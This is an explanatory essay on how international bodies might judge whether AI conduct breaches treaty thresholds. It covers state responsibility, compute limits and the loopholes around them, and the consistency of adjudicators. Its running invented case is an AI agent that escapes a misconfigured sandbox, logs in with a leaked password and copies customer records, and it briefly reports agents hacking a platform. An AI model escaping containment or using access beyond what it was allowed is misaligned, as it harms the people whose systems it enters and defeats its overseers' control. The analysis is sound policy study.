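# International bodies that decide whether AI conduct crosses a legal threshold

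## What it means to decide that AI conduct crosses a legal threshold

Campaigners, UN officials and some governments want international limits on what artificial intelligence (AI) systems may do. If a treaty sets such a limit, for example by forbidding AI systems to break into computers, some institution has to establish after a break-in which system did it, whether the treaty forbids that act, and which state, if any, is responsible. The limit set in the legal text is a *threshold*, and an official decision on whether particular conduct crossed it is a *determination*. Campaigners use the term *red lines* for the strictest thresholds, which absolutely prohibit an AI use or behaviour. International bodies already make determinations about chemical weapons, nuclear safeguards and trade. As of December 2026 no global body is known to make them for AI, and people who want one disagree about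 whether its members should be diplomats, judges or technical specialists.

### One case in six steps

An invented case shows what the decision involves. A private company in state A builds an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little human supervision. To test how well the agent finds security holes, the company runs it in a sandbox, a closed network with no route to the internet. But one setting is wrong, and the agent gets out. It uses a leaked password to log in to a server owned by a shipping company in state B and copies 4,000 customer records. Nobody in A told the agent to go there. Both states belong to a treaty with a clause against access to computers by AI systems without the owner's permission.

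The case resembles real events. OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts. At a summit in Barbados that November, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that an AI laboratory should have to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

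Before anyone pays, the case has to pass through six steps.

1. **Complaint.** Someone puts the case before a body. That could be B's government, the shipping company or the body's own staff. If only governments may complain, B might keep quiet because it is negotiating a trade deal with A, and then no determination ever follows.
2. **Fact-finding.** Investigators establish what the system did, before anyone judges whether it was lawful. They need the server's logs from B and the test records from A, and the developer holds the test records. They also have to rule out a human intruder who had the same leaked password.
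3. **Application of the threshold.** A decision-maker sets the facts beside the text. Does the clause cover a system under test, or only one on the market? Did the shipping company give a sort of permission if it had published the password by mistake?
4. **Attribution.** This legal step turns the system's conduct into the conduct of a company or a state.
5. **Consequence.** The possibilities run from a public warning through compensation to an order that stops the test programme. Doing nothing is also possible.
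6. **Review.** A or the developer objects that the investigators misread the logs, and someone decides whether to reopen the case.

A treaty can assign each step to a different institution. B's government might complain, an inspectorate of engineers find the facts, a tribunal apply the threshold and settle attribution, a council of member states choose the consequence, and an appeal chamber hear objections. The inspectorate is an *expert body*, made up of specialists who assess evidence as individuals rather than on behalf of a government. The tribunal is a *judicial body*, whose independent members apply law and give reasons. The council is a *political body*, whose members represent governments and vote as instructed. A treaty could also give all six steps to the council, or it could make the threshold *self-judging*, so that A decides without outside review whether the conduct crosses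 it.

The formal division of roles can mislead. If the engineers may only report facts, but they report that the agent entered "without permission", they have applied the threshold, because permission was the disputed point. And even a tribunal's careful determination changes little for the shipping company if the council then votes for no consequence.

### What the threshold measures

The treaty in the invented case prohibits a behaviour. Its drafters could have chosen a different threshold, and the same break-in would then have led to a different decision.

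| Threshold on | What the decision-maker examines | Result in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the system can do, as tests measure it | Crossed if the agent can break into defended networks, even had it never left the sandbox |
| Behaviour | What the system did | Crossed at the login |
| Use | What people did with the system | Probably not crossed: the developer ran a test and set out to attack nobody |
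| Harm | What happened to the victims | Depends on how much damage 4,000 copied records amount to |
| Training computation | How much arithmetic went into training the system | The break-in has no bearing on it |

Unlike the other thresholds, one based on training computation can be applied without studying the system's conduct. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens comes to 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would exceed a treaty threshold of 10²⁵. With 8 trillion tokens, the result is 9.6 × 10²⁴ and the model would fall below the threshold, though the two agents might well behave alike outside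 a sandbox.

A threshold of this sort is a *rule*, which the drafters fix in advance, leaving little to judge. A ban on "unacceptable risk" is a *standard*, which requires somebody to judge case by case what people ought to tolerate. A standard gives the decision-maker more *discretion*, meaning room to reach more than one lawful answer on the same facts. A rule still leaves some discretion. Two honest inspectors could disagree about how to calculate the total, such as whether to include later rounds of training or runs that the developer threw away.

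Discretion matters here because it can make decisions less consistent. Consistency means deciding like cases alike, over time and across states. Suppose that a year later an agent from state C enters a server in state D in the same way. A body that condemned A but excuses C needs a relevant difference between the cases, and C being a more useful ally doesn't count. A loose standard makes it easy to come up with a respectable difference after the fact.

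The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the best-known proposal for AI prohibitions, contains several sorts of threshold and mixes some of them together. This open appeal, which campaigners launched in September 2025, divides red lines into uses and behaviours. Among the uses, a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority to an AI system is fairly close to a rule, while a ban on using lethal weapons without "meaningful human control" is a standard. The text explains behaviours as what AI systems *can do*, which confuses behaviour with capability. One example in this category is a ban on the uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. A body that applied this line to the invented case would have to decide whether an escape from a sandbox is a "release", whether the agent could disrupt infrastructure (which would require tests, since it only copied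 records), and perhaps whether a shipping company counts as infrastructure. The campaign does not endorse particular red lines and leaves exact definitions to scientists and diplomats, so this is less an error than unfinished work. The decision-maker will have to settle whatever the drafters leave vague.

Vagueness can also come from differences between legal systems. States disagree on what counts as discrimination because the law protects different groups in different jurisdictions (World Economic Forum, 2025). A global ban on discriminatory AI would therefore produce different results in different countries, even if every official applied it faithfully.

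### Whose conduct it is

Even if investigators establish that the agent entered the server without permission, State A may still have broken no obligation, because the agent belongs to a private company and treaties bind states.

The usual guide to this problem is the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal specialists, finished in 2001. International courts treat much of their content as binding custom, although the articles are not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to the state and breaches one of its obligations. Three of the articles set out the main ways conduct can be attributed to a state.

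Article 4 covers organs of the state. If A's army or a government testing institute had run the agent, the break-in would be A's own conduct, and under Article 7 this holds even if the organ exceeded its instructions. Article 5 applies the same rule to bodies outside the government when the law empowers them to exercise governmental authority and they are acting in that capacity. It could cover a private laboratory with a statutory power to certify AI systems while the laboratory is certifying. It does not cover the developer in the invented case, because the developer was testing its own product.

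That leaves Article 8, on private persons who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice has read "control" narrowly. In its 1986 Nicaragua judgment, it held that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels but did not attribute their abuses to the United States, because the evidence did not show effective control over the operations in question. By that standard, a research grant or a licence to operate would not make the developer's test the conduct of A, and even a government contract might not. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to a private party does not generally take on the risk that the party will carry them out unlawfully.

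The drafters of Article 8 had no reason to consider AI in 2001. Article 8 covers the conduct of persons, and an AI agent is not a person in law. The natural reading is that the relevant conduct is the company's running of a powerful system behind a faulty barrier, with the agent as its instrument. On that reading, A's responsibility depends on how far the government controlled the company, not on whether the company could have stopped the agent once it had got past the barrier.

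State A can also be responsible without the company's conduct being attributed to it. A state has a duty not to knowingly let people use its territory to injure the rights of other states, as the Court said in substance in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. This duty of *due diligence* requires A to take the measures that a government in its position reasonably could, but not to guarantee that no harm will cross the border. B would have an argument if A's regulator had read three reports of leaking sandboxes and done nothing, but a weak one if nobody in A's government knew of the test or had reason to know. B also faces a prior objection, since states dispute how far the general duty applies to computer networks. In 2015, a UN group of governmental experts listed a version of it among voluntary norms.

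Whether A has breached the treaty therefore depends on how the treaty words the state's obligation. If the clause says that parties shall not use AI agents to enter foreign computers, the break-in does not breach it, because A did not use the agent. If the clause obliges each party to prevent such entry by anyone under its jurisdiction, A's own failure to supervise can be the breach, and the deciding body has to judge whether the supervision was good enough, which is again a standard that leaves it discretion. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is stricter, making states responsible for national activities in space even when private companies carry them out. A similar clause for AI would attribute the break-in to A almost automatically, but it would be a heavy demand on a state with many AI developers. Under any of these clauses, B could still prosecute the developer under its own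 criminal law, and the shipping company could still sue, but those are national proceedings and can end differently in each country.

### Where things stood in December 2026

The *Global Call*, signed by more than 300 prominent people, urges governments to reach an agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". It does not demand a new institution by that date, although people sometimes read it that way. Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, one of its lead organisers, told reporters that an independent global institution "with teeth" would be needed eventually, according to *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*. In late November, about five weeks before the deadline, the news was still about appeals and preliminary talks on whether and how to negotiate.

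The United Nations has built institutions that study and discuss AI. The General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel for a term from February 2026, by 117 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* describes the panel's task as a yearly report analysing existing research. In the invented case, the panel could write about sandbox escapes in general, but its described task includes no power to demand the developer's logs. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's companion, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The same week brought an AI for Good Global Commission of heads of state, UN leaders and company executives. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026)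 points out that the commission cannot make rules either. It also reports that the deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency conceded that binding global frameworks are essentially out of reach in the current political climate.

In the autumn, several people called for something stronger, mostly for the early steps of reporting and fact-finding. On 7 September the UN rights chief, Volker Türk, asked the Human Rights Council for common safety limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). At the Security Council on 23 September, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for fast systems to report and classify them. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*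 (2026) reports both speeches.

On 23 November, at the Barbados summit, Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop within a year a framework for AI risk management "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). That phrase might one day describe a body that makes determinations, but it is probably not a reason to expect one now. Three days earlier, his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said of the framework that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation" (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

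In September President Trump told the General Assembly that his government opposed every effort to set up a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). China, which has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, argued at the Security Council for restrictions and close cooperation.

The split extends beyond those two. In *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, told Goldberg that some developing countries had suspected that talk of AI safety was a way to deny them the technology. She now sees more agreement on safety, but a government that still holds that suspicion has little reason to trust a body that would rule on its companies' systems.

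Negotiators have tried longest to set a legal threshold for autonomous weapons, and they still have not agreed on one. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that talks in Geneva ended in November with a two-year extension, although nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly. The talks need the consent of every member state, so a few arms-producing states could refuse to agree.

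A UN General Assembly committee adopted a Russian-drafted resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The resolution mainly addresses access to the technology and the danger of monopoly. It excludes military uses, and its reported contents include no body to decide whether AI conduct crosses a legal threshold.

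The United States and China have also dealt with each other directly. *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech* (Slodkowski, 2026) reports that before the two presidents met in September, Washington proposed a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents with national security implications. The Center on International Cooperation lists a narrow deal on AI incidents among that week's results. If A and B were these two countries, either could use such a channel to warn the other within hours that an agent had got loose, but each government would still decide for itself whether the break-in was unlawful.

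## Theory: how discretion affects consistency

Even if governments A and B both investigate the break-in and share every log, they could reach opposite answers in good faith, because the clause may allow discretion and people weigh the same evidence differently. Treaty drafters can leave less room for judgement, and whoever designs the deciding body can choose how many people judge and where they come from. Some of these choices reduce disagreement, but at least one popular choice can increase it.

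### The cost of deciding in advance

*Rules Versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, is the classic economic account of the problem and treats the choice between rules and standards as one of timing, since somebody has to work out what the law forbids either before anyone acts or afterwards. Rules therefore usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to apply and to obey, since a company has to pay for advice on what an adjudicator might later decide.

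On this account, whether a precise rule is worth writing depends largely on how often the question comes up. In an invented example, states would spend $30 million on studies and negotiations to fix a precise rule for testing AI agents, but only $5 million to agree on the phrase "adequate containment". Each later case would cost $0.5 million under the rule and $3 million under the phrase, including the developers' legal advice. The rule costs $25 million more at the start and saves $2.5 million per case, so it pays for itself after ten cases. The rule is cheaper for conduct that recurs in much the same form. If cases come up only twice in a decade, and differ each time, the states will have paid for detail they didn't need.

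Kaplow also expects people to follow a rule more closely when they can easily find out what it requires. An engineer can tell that "no agent tests on a machine with a network connection" requires her to disconnect the machine before testing, but she would have to guess what "adequate containment" requires.

A rule this clear matches harm only roughly, because drafters have to pick a feature that they can describe in advance. The ban on network connections would be what lawyers call overinclusive, because it would forbid a harmless test of a chess program. It would also be underinclusive, because it would permit a dangerous test on an isolated machine from which an employee later carries files home on a memory stick. Kaplow separates both problems from the question of timing, because they depend on how simple the law is. Drafters could add exceptions for chess programs and a clause on memory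 sticks, though they would have to negotiate each one. An adjudicator could also apply a standard crudely.

### A computation limit and "loss of human control"

A limit on training computation shows why rules are attractive. Computation is easy to count and hard to hide, and the chips come from a concentrated industry, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes. Two auditors with the same records should get nearly the same total.

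Bodies applying a compute limit would agree on whether a model crosses it, but training compute is only loosely related to danger. A company that spends 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a weather model crosses a limit of 10²⁵, although the model can't break into computer systems. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes several ways to stay under a limit without giving up capability. A developer can use an existing model to teach a new one, a technique called distillation, and similar forms of reuse can reduce training compute by a factor of up to about ten. A developer can also enlarge a model it has already trained, which reduces training compute by between 20% and 76%.

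Developers can reduce training the most by increasing inference, the computation a model uses when it answers a question or carries out a task. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normally efficient amount of inference usually makes up for about 100 times less training. A developer who wants the abilities of a 10²⁶ FLOP model could then train one with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the limit, and let it work longer on each task. This would be far too expensive for a chatbot with millions of users, but it might be cheap for an agent that needs to get into one bank. The exact ratios are uncertain because the estimates come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes.

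A fixed limit also becomes outdated. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 3.7 × 10²³ after three years, and at the fastest, about 1.7 × 10²³ after one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted" for this reason.

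"Loss of human control" has the opposite properties. It covers a small model as readily as a large one and doesn't go out of date. Some campaigners already want a duty to act on it. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) mentions a set of guidelines that called for a "Termination Obligation" once a system is no longer under human control. But assessors can reasonably disagree about whether control has been lost. Suppose the agent that escaped from its sandbox in state A was loose for four hours, and the engineers could have shut it down at any moment had they known. One assessor might say that humans kept control because the off switch worked, while another might say that they lost it because nobody was in a position to use the switch.

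The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* says that prohibited behaviour should be well defined and measurable, but acknowledges that some of its own examples do not meet this standard. For instance, whether a chatbot's advice helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction depends on what the user intends and already knows, so an assessor would have to judge the user as well as the system.

### Noise and bias

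Assessors' ratings can vary in two ways. *Noise* is random variation. For example, the same specialist might call an escape serious on Monday and minor on Thursday, or two equally strict specialists might notice different lines in the log. *Bias* is a consistent difference in one direction. If assessors from state B rate every escape as somewhat worse than assessors from state A do, they are biased relative to that group, even if nobody knows which group is right.

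Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, models both the leniency and the inconsistency of Canadian judges who hear refugee appeals. In the model, leniency is a judge's personal threshold for how strong a case must be, and inconsistency is the spread of the judge's errors in assessing that strength. Norris finds that judges who approve the same share of applicants often disagree about which applicants to approve. Older models ruled out such disagreement because they assumed that judges saw the strength of a case perfectly.

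The share of cases that a judge decides one way reveals little about consistency. Fischman's *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* defines inconsistency as the chance that two judges would decide a randomly chosen case differently. In his hypothetical example, two judges who each find for the plaintiff half of the time might agree on every case or on none. He also compares two US Supreme Court justices, Clarence Thomas and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who voted in the liberal direction in 29% and 62% of cases, respectively, during the 2000–2009 terms. From those figures alone, their rate of disagreement could be anywhere from 33% (if all of his liberal votes coincided with hers) to 91% (if none did).

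Fischman also distinguishes inconsistency from error. Two judges who decide every case wrongly in the same way are perfectly consistent. Adding a third who is always right makes the court less consistent but more accurate. Consistency still has value apart from accuracy, because it lets people predict how the law will treat them and keeps similar parties from getting different outcomes.

### How often two assessors disagree

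A simple model shows how much the noise matters. Suppose that the severity of an escape has a true value *x* and that the treaty prohibits anything above a threshold *T*. An assessor perceives *x* plus a random error. The errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation *s*, which measures how widely the assessors' readings scatter. The assessor finds a violation if the perceived value exceeds *T*, which happens with probability

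p = Φ((x − T)/s)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

On a severity scale from 0 to 100, let *T* be 60 and *s* be 10. An escape with a true severity of 70 lies one *s* above the threshold, so p = Φ(1), or about 84%. If two such assessors judge it separately, the chance that the first finds a violation and the second doesn't is p(1 − p). The reverse is equally likely, so the chance that they disagree is 2p(1 − p), or about 27%. For an escape exactly at the threshold, it is 50%, the same as if each assessor had tossed a coin. At a severity of 80, two *s* above the threshold, it falls to 4%.

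Panels make decisions more consistent in clear cases. If each assessor independently finds a violation with probability p, a panel of three that decides by majority finds one with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). When p is 84%, the panel's probability is 93%. Two such panels disagree 13% of the time about the escape at 70, half as often as two single assessors.

Larger national panels can increase disagreement when the two states' assessors lean in opposite directions. Suppose assessors from state B perceive every escape as half an *s* worse than it is, and those from state A as half an *s* milder. This is equivalent to giving B's assessors a threshold of 55 and A's a threshold of 65. For an escape at the true threshold of 60, an assessor from B finds a violation 69% of the time and one from A 31% of the time, and the two disagree in 57% of cases. If each state replaces its assessor with a national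 panel of three, disagreement rises to 65%, because a majority decides in the direction of its members' lean more often than a single member would (77% against 69% for B). With national panels of nine, disagreement reaches 80%.

| True severity | Single assessors, no lean | Panels of three, no lean | Single assessors, opposite leans | National panels of three, opposite leans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
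| 60 (at the threshold) | 50% | 50% | 57% | 65% |
| 70 (one *s* above) | 27% | 13% | 33% | 23% |
| 80 (two *s* above) | 4% | under 1% | 7% | 1% |

Averaging removes noise but not bias. Larger national panels still agree more often about the escape at 70, because it exceeds both sides' effective thresholds. The bias is a problem only for cases between 55 and 65, where very large national panels would contradict each other almost every time. A body may see many of these cases, because governments have little reason to contest the obvious ones and developers who know where the limit is may work right up to it.

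The model overstates the benefit of panels by assuming that members err independently. If all three rely on the same faulty log from the developer, they share its error, and adding members does not reduce it. The model also assumes that there is a true value to find, which is plausible for a count of computation or a test score. For "loss of human control", the true value may be only the average opinion of competent people, and near the threshold the law may not require one answer. Fischman calls this *indeterminacy* and measures it as the share of cases in which the law requires no unique result.

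### Remedies

In the model, decisions become more alike if *s* shrinks, if the leans move closer together, or if the same people decide like cases. Guidelines mostly shrink *s*. A guideline for the invented treaty might state that humans have lost control once an agent acts outside its permitted network for ten minutes without any operator knowing. If such guidance halved *s* from 10 to 5, the escape at 70 would lie two *s* above the threshold, and disagreement between single assessors without a lean would fall from 27% to 4%. That is a larger reduction than panels of three achieve, and guidelines would probably cost less.

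But if the guideline reduces the noise in everyone's perception and leaves the national leans at 5 points, disagreement between single assessors at the threshold rises from 57% to 73%, because less noise masks the difference between the two sides. Guidance therefore has to address the points on which states differ, such as whether an unused off switch counts as control.

American officials have used guidelines to make decisions more consistent. Fischman notes that studies of disparity between judges helped motivate the federal sentencing guidelines, and that the Social Security Administration justified its grid for disability decisions in the same way. But any text may only loosely constrain the people who apply it. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) tested 61 US federal judges in an experiment on whether law influences decisions and whether rules do so more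 than standards. They concluded that law does influence decisions, but less than previously thought.

Precedent should work like a guideline that grows case by case. Once a tribunal has held that an unused off switch is not control, that part of the standard becomes a rule that later panels don't have to settle again, provided they follow the earlier decision. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) reports an experiment in which 299 judges from seven countries had up to 55 minutes to decide the same international criminal appeal. The experiment randomly varied whether an earlier decision favoured the defendant, and the effect of this precedent was barely detectable. Members of a permanent tribunal might follow precedent more closely, since they would have to face colleagues whose decisions they had ignored, whereas the judges in the experiment worked alone on an unfamiliar case. Even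 then, following precedent would spread a mistaken first decision as efficiently as a sound one.

A duty to give written reasons is supposed to expose bias or shame assessors out of it, but the evidence is discouraging. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) describes an earlier experiment on judges that varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant traits of the defendant. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more. It had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the decision against the two defendants differed by 45 percent. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but never mentioned the defendants' traits. An assessor who goes easier on an ally's laboratory could likewise write a careful opinion about log files that never mentions the alliance.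 Written reasons are still useful for catching honest mistakes, such as a misread timestamp, because a reviewer can compare them with the evidence.

Mixed panels offset their members' leans. If each panel has one assessor from A, one from B and one without a lean, two such panels disagree 50% of the time at the threshold, the same rate as if nobody leaned. For the escape at 70, they disagree 14% of the time, compared with 23% for national panels. Fischman notes that some American scholars have proposed balancing appeal panels by party for much the same reason. The arrangement works only if the designers know who leans which way. A seat for each region would balance the panel if leans followed geography, but an assessor may be strict towards a rival and mild towards an ally, in which case the lean depends on the defendant.

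Norris finds that judges became much more consistent with experience, especially in their first year. Judges whom the Canadian government appointed after a 1988 reform, which gave a committee of legal experts a veto over candidates, were also more consistent. This is an argument for staffing an AI body with professionally screened members who serve long terms, rather than diplomats who rotate every two years.

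The remaining option is a single appeal body, which would review decisions from every state. This would make decisions more consistent, but any lean the body had would affect all defendants. If a three-member appeal panel shared the half-*s* lean of B's assessors, it would decide two identical escapes at the threshold differently 35% of the time, compared with 65% for national panels with opposite leans. It would also condemn half of the escapes with a true severity of 55, which are lawful, while a panel without the lean would condemn 23% of them.

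An appeal body also corrects only errors in the cases that reach it. In the Canadian system, one judge decides whether a refugee's case deserves a full hearing before another. About 3,700 cases succeeded between 1995 and 2012, and Norris estimates that roughly 11,400 would have succeeded if every case had received a full hearing. If an AI treaty let only developers found in breach appeal, wrongful acquittals would stand. The appeal body could instead look for errors itself. *Statistical Precedent Allocating Judicial Attention* (2020) proposes that American appeal courts use statistics on past decisions to find likely errors and unsettled areas of law, and concentrate on those. This method needs many past decisions, which a new AI body would lack for years.

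### When technology outruns the text

Defenders of discretion reasonably reply that fixed limits can also produce inconsistent decisions. If two equally dangerous agents fall on opposite sides of a computation limit, an auditor who applies the limit flawlessly will still treat them differently. Developers also have a reason to stay just below a limit once it is public. An assessor with discretion can consider what the agents do, not just which side of the limit they fall on.

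Pistillo and Villalobos would amend the rule to count fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) towards the total once it exceeds 15% of the original training computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts typical fine-tuning below 1%, so most of it would still not be counted. For reused models, they would have regulators assume a saving of up to about ten times, but "up to" brings discretion back by letting inspectors choose the multiplier. If a developer distilled a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an inspector who multiplies by two gets 6 × 10²⁴, below a limit of 10²⁵, while one who multiplies by five gets 1.5 × 10²⁵, above it. A treaty would therefore have to fix the multiplier as well. They also propose counting inference, but that rule would become outdated too, since *Beyond Training* (2026) predicts that the amount of computation that distinguishes highly capable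 inference will keep falling.

A drafter could also define the limit by equivalent performance. An early version of a Californian AI bill covered any model that one could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That wording closes the distillation loophole and doesn't need an update every year, but it replaces a count of operations with a forecast of test scores, on which experts will differ. Legislators replaced this definition before the bill passed, and the governor then vetoed the bill.

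The need to adapt a limit is a weaker argument for discretion than it looks, because the limit doesn't have to change in the middle of a case. A treaty can let a body revise it at fixed intervals, for everyone and for the future only, much as EU law lets the European Commission amend the EU's computation threshold. Such a revision can be wrong, but it can't favour C over A after both have acted, unless the revisers draft it with one of them in mind. The drawback is that the first developer to find a gap escapes the limit. If the limit loses most of its meaning within a year, as the faster estimates imply, quite a few developers might escape it.

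A treaty can also use the rule only to select cases. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats the computation limit as an initial filter, and under the scheme in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), developers above the limit have to carry out extensive risk assessments. Everyone then knows in advance which developers the assessors will examine, and the assessors use discretion only in those cases. Models below the limit are not examined, however dangerous they are. If the company in state A had trained its agent with 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, no assessor would have looked at it before the break-in, so the treaty would need a separate provision for incidents to trigger an examination.

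## Theory: should states, judges or experts decide?

A treaty that requires an examination after every break-in must also specify who conducts it. Its drafters could send state B's complaint to a council of diplomats, a court or a panel of engineers, or they could let state A judge its own developer. Defenders of these options disagree partly about fairness, but more about why a government would obey a decision it dislikes.

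### A council of governments

International bodies have no police. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* lists three ways to compel a state that has broken international law: an international court, countermeasures by the injured state (such as sanctions), and a UN Security Council decision. It makes sense for governments to decide when sanctions are due, because they have to carry them out and they know before they vote what they are prepared to enforce.

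Diplomats can also consider the possible consequences of a decision. Suppose A and B have troops on a disputed border, and a public finding against A would strengthen the hawks on both sides. A council could postpone the finding while A quietly pays the shipping company and repairs the sandbox, but a judge who thinks the login breached the treaty has to say so. A council can also handle secret evidence more easily. If B traced the agent by tapping A's networks, it might brief a few friendly ambassadors privately, but it would be very unlikely to give the intercepts to a court that must show them to A.

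A council can offer powerful states enough control to keep them in the treaty, as the UN's founders did when they gave five states a veto in the Security Council. An AI treaty without the states where the main developers work would regulate very little. But a state with a veto can protect its own companies and those of its allies, while developers from other states face judgment. Just Security notes that geopolitical divides often prevent the Security Council from acting.

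### Judges

Weak states have the most to gain from a court. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, a review essay on AI and international law, Chesterman (2025) cites a UN advisory body's survey of prominent international efforts to govern AI. The wealthy G7 countries were party to all of them, and more than a hundred states to none. If B is one of the hundred, it has little to trade for votes in a council. In a court, B can put its case on the same terms as A, and A can challenge B's logs before anyone condemns A. The judges then have to explain their decision, so the next claimant can argue from it.

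Precedent might matter more for AI than for other technologies. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose that an AI system's behaviour should count as compatible with human rights if and only if a designated system of adjudication would judge it so. Developers would train their systems to predict how the adjudicators would rule and to discard any plan they would probably reject, so few cases would reach a judge. This would also ease the problem of speed, because the AI system would check each plan before acting on it.

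The adjudicators' decisions must then be consistent, because they serve as the correct answers in training. If two panels decide identical escapes differently, the system has no clear threshold to learn. Even with consistent decisions, a new court would have issued few for the system to train on. The proposal also needs AI systems that can foresee the effects of their actions, and Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge that the form and degree of such capabilities remain partly speculative.

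### Specialists

Diplomats and judges need help to read server logs. An engineer might be able to tell in an afternoon whether the timestamps fit an automated agent or a human intruder, while a court would have to appoint that engineer, wait for a report and hear the other side's expert. Specialists can also revise their tests between cases, without waiting years for states to amend a treaty. Chesterman treats time as a separate part of the governance problem because companies release new capabilities quickly.

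Technical competence helps less when the threshold is a standard, because an expert can know exactly how the agent got out without knowing how much risk the people of B should have to tolerate.

Recruiting independent experts is also difficult. Chesterman reports that around 70% of graduates with a PhD in AI now go into industry, compared with about 20% two decades ago. Many of the people who understand the newest systems therefore work for the companies that an expert body would investigate, or may want to work for them later. The treaty could bar a developer's current staff from its own case, but barring everyone with ties to the industry would leave few people who could do the work.

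### Each state for itself

The principled argument for self-judging thresholds is sovereignty, because A's government answers to its own citizens for their security and jobs, and foreign officials do not. The practical argument, which is probably stronger, is that a self-judging treaty may be the only kind the United States would sign, since it rejects global control of AI. Such a treaty could still oblige A to investigate every escape and publish its reasons, which is more than A has to do now.

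States have often reserved decisions for themselves. When the United States accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in 1946, it excluded matters within its domestic jurisdiction "as determined by the United States". In *Why States Create International Tribunals*, the legal scholars Helfer and Slaughter (2005) describe such exclusions as common.

A clause can also be partly self-judging. The security exception in world trade law covers measures that a state "considers" necessary. In 2019 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel held that the state decides what is necessary, but that a panel can check whether there was an emergency in international relations. Helfer and Slaughter point to a milder form in the WTO's antidumping agreement. If a provision has more than one permissible interpretation, a panel must accept a measure based on any of them. Under a similar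 AI clause, A could decide that humans had kept control because the off switch worked, and reviewers would ask only whether the text permits that reading.

However, reserving the decision can backfire. In 1957 Norway defeated a French claim at the ICJ by invoking France's self-judging reservation, because such reservations apply reciprocally. If A may clear its own laboratories, it has little basis to object when C clears a laboratory whose agent has robbed a bank in A.

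### The dispute over independent tribunals

The scholarly argument about who should decide has mostly concerned courts. Keohane, Moravcsik and Slaughter (2000), in *Legalized Dispute Resolution*, compare tribunals by their independence from governments, access (who can bring a case) and embeddedness (how far domestic legal systems put the judgments into effect). In interstate dispute resolution, governments keep close control of all three. In transnational dispute resolution, individuals and private groups have significant influence. Under an interstate system, the shipping company would have to persuade B's foreign ministry to complain, while under a transnational one it could file its own claim, and a court in A could make the developer pay. Keohane and colleagues expect the transnational type to constrain governments more, partly because private groups that benefit from a judgment make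 it harder for their government to ignore.

Posner and Yoo (2005) argue in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals* that independence does not make international tribunals more effective and may well make them less so. They call a tribunal dependent when the disputing states choose its members for a single dispute and do not have to use them again. In an independent tribunal, judges serve fixed terms and states cannot veto them case by case.

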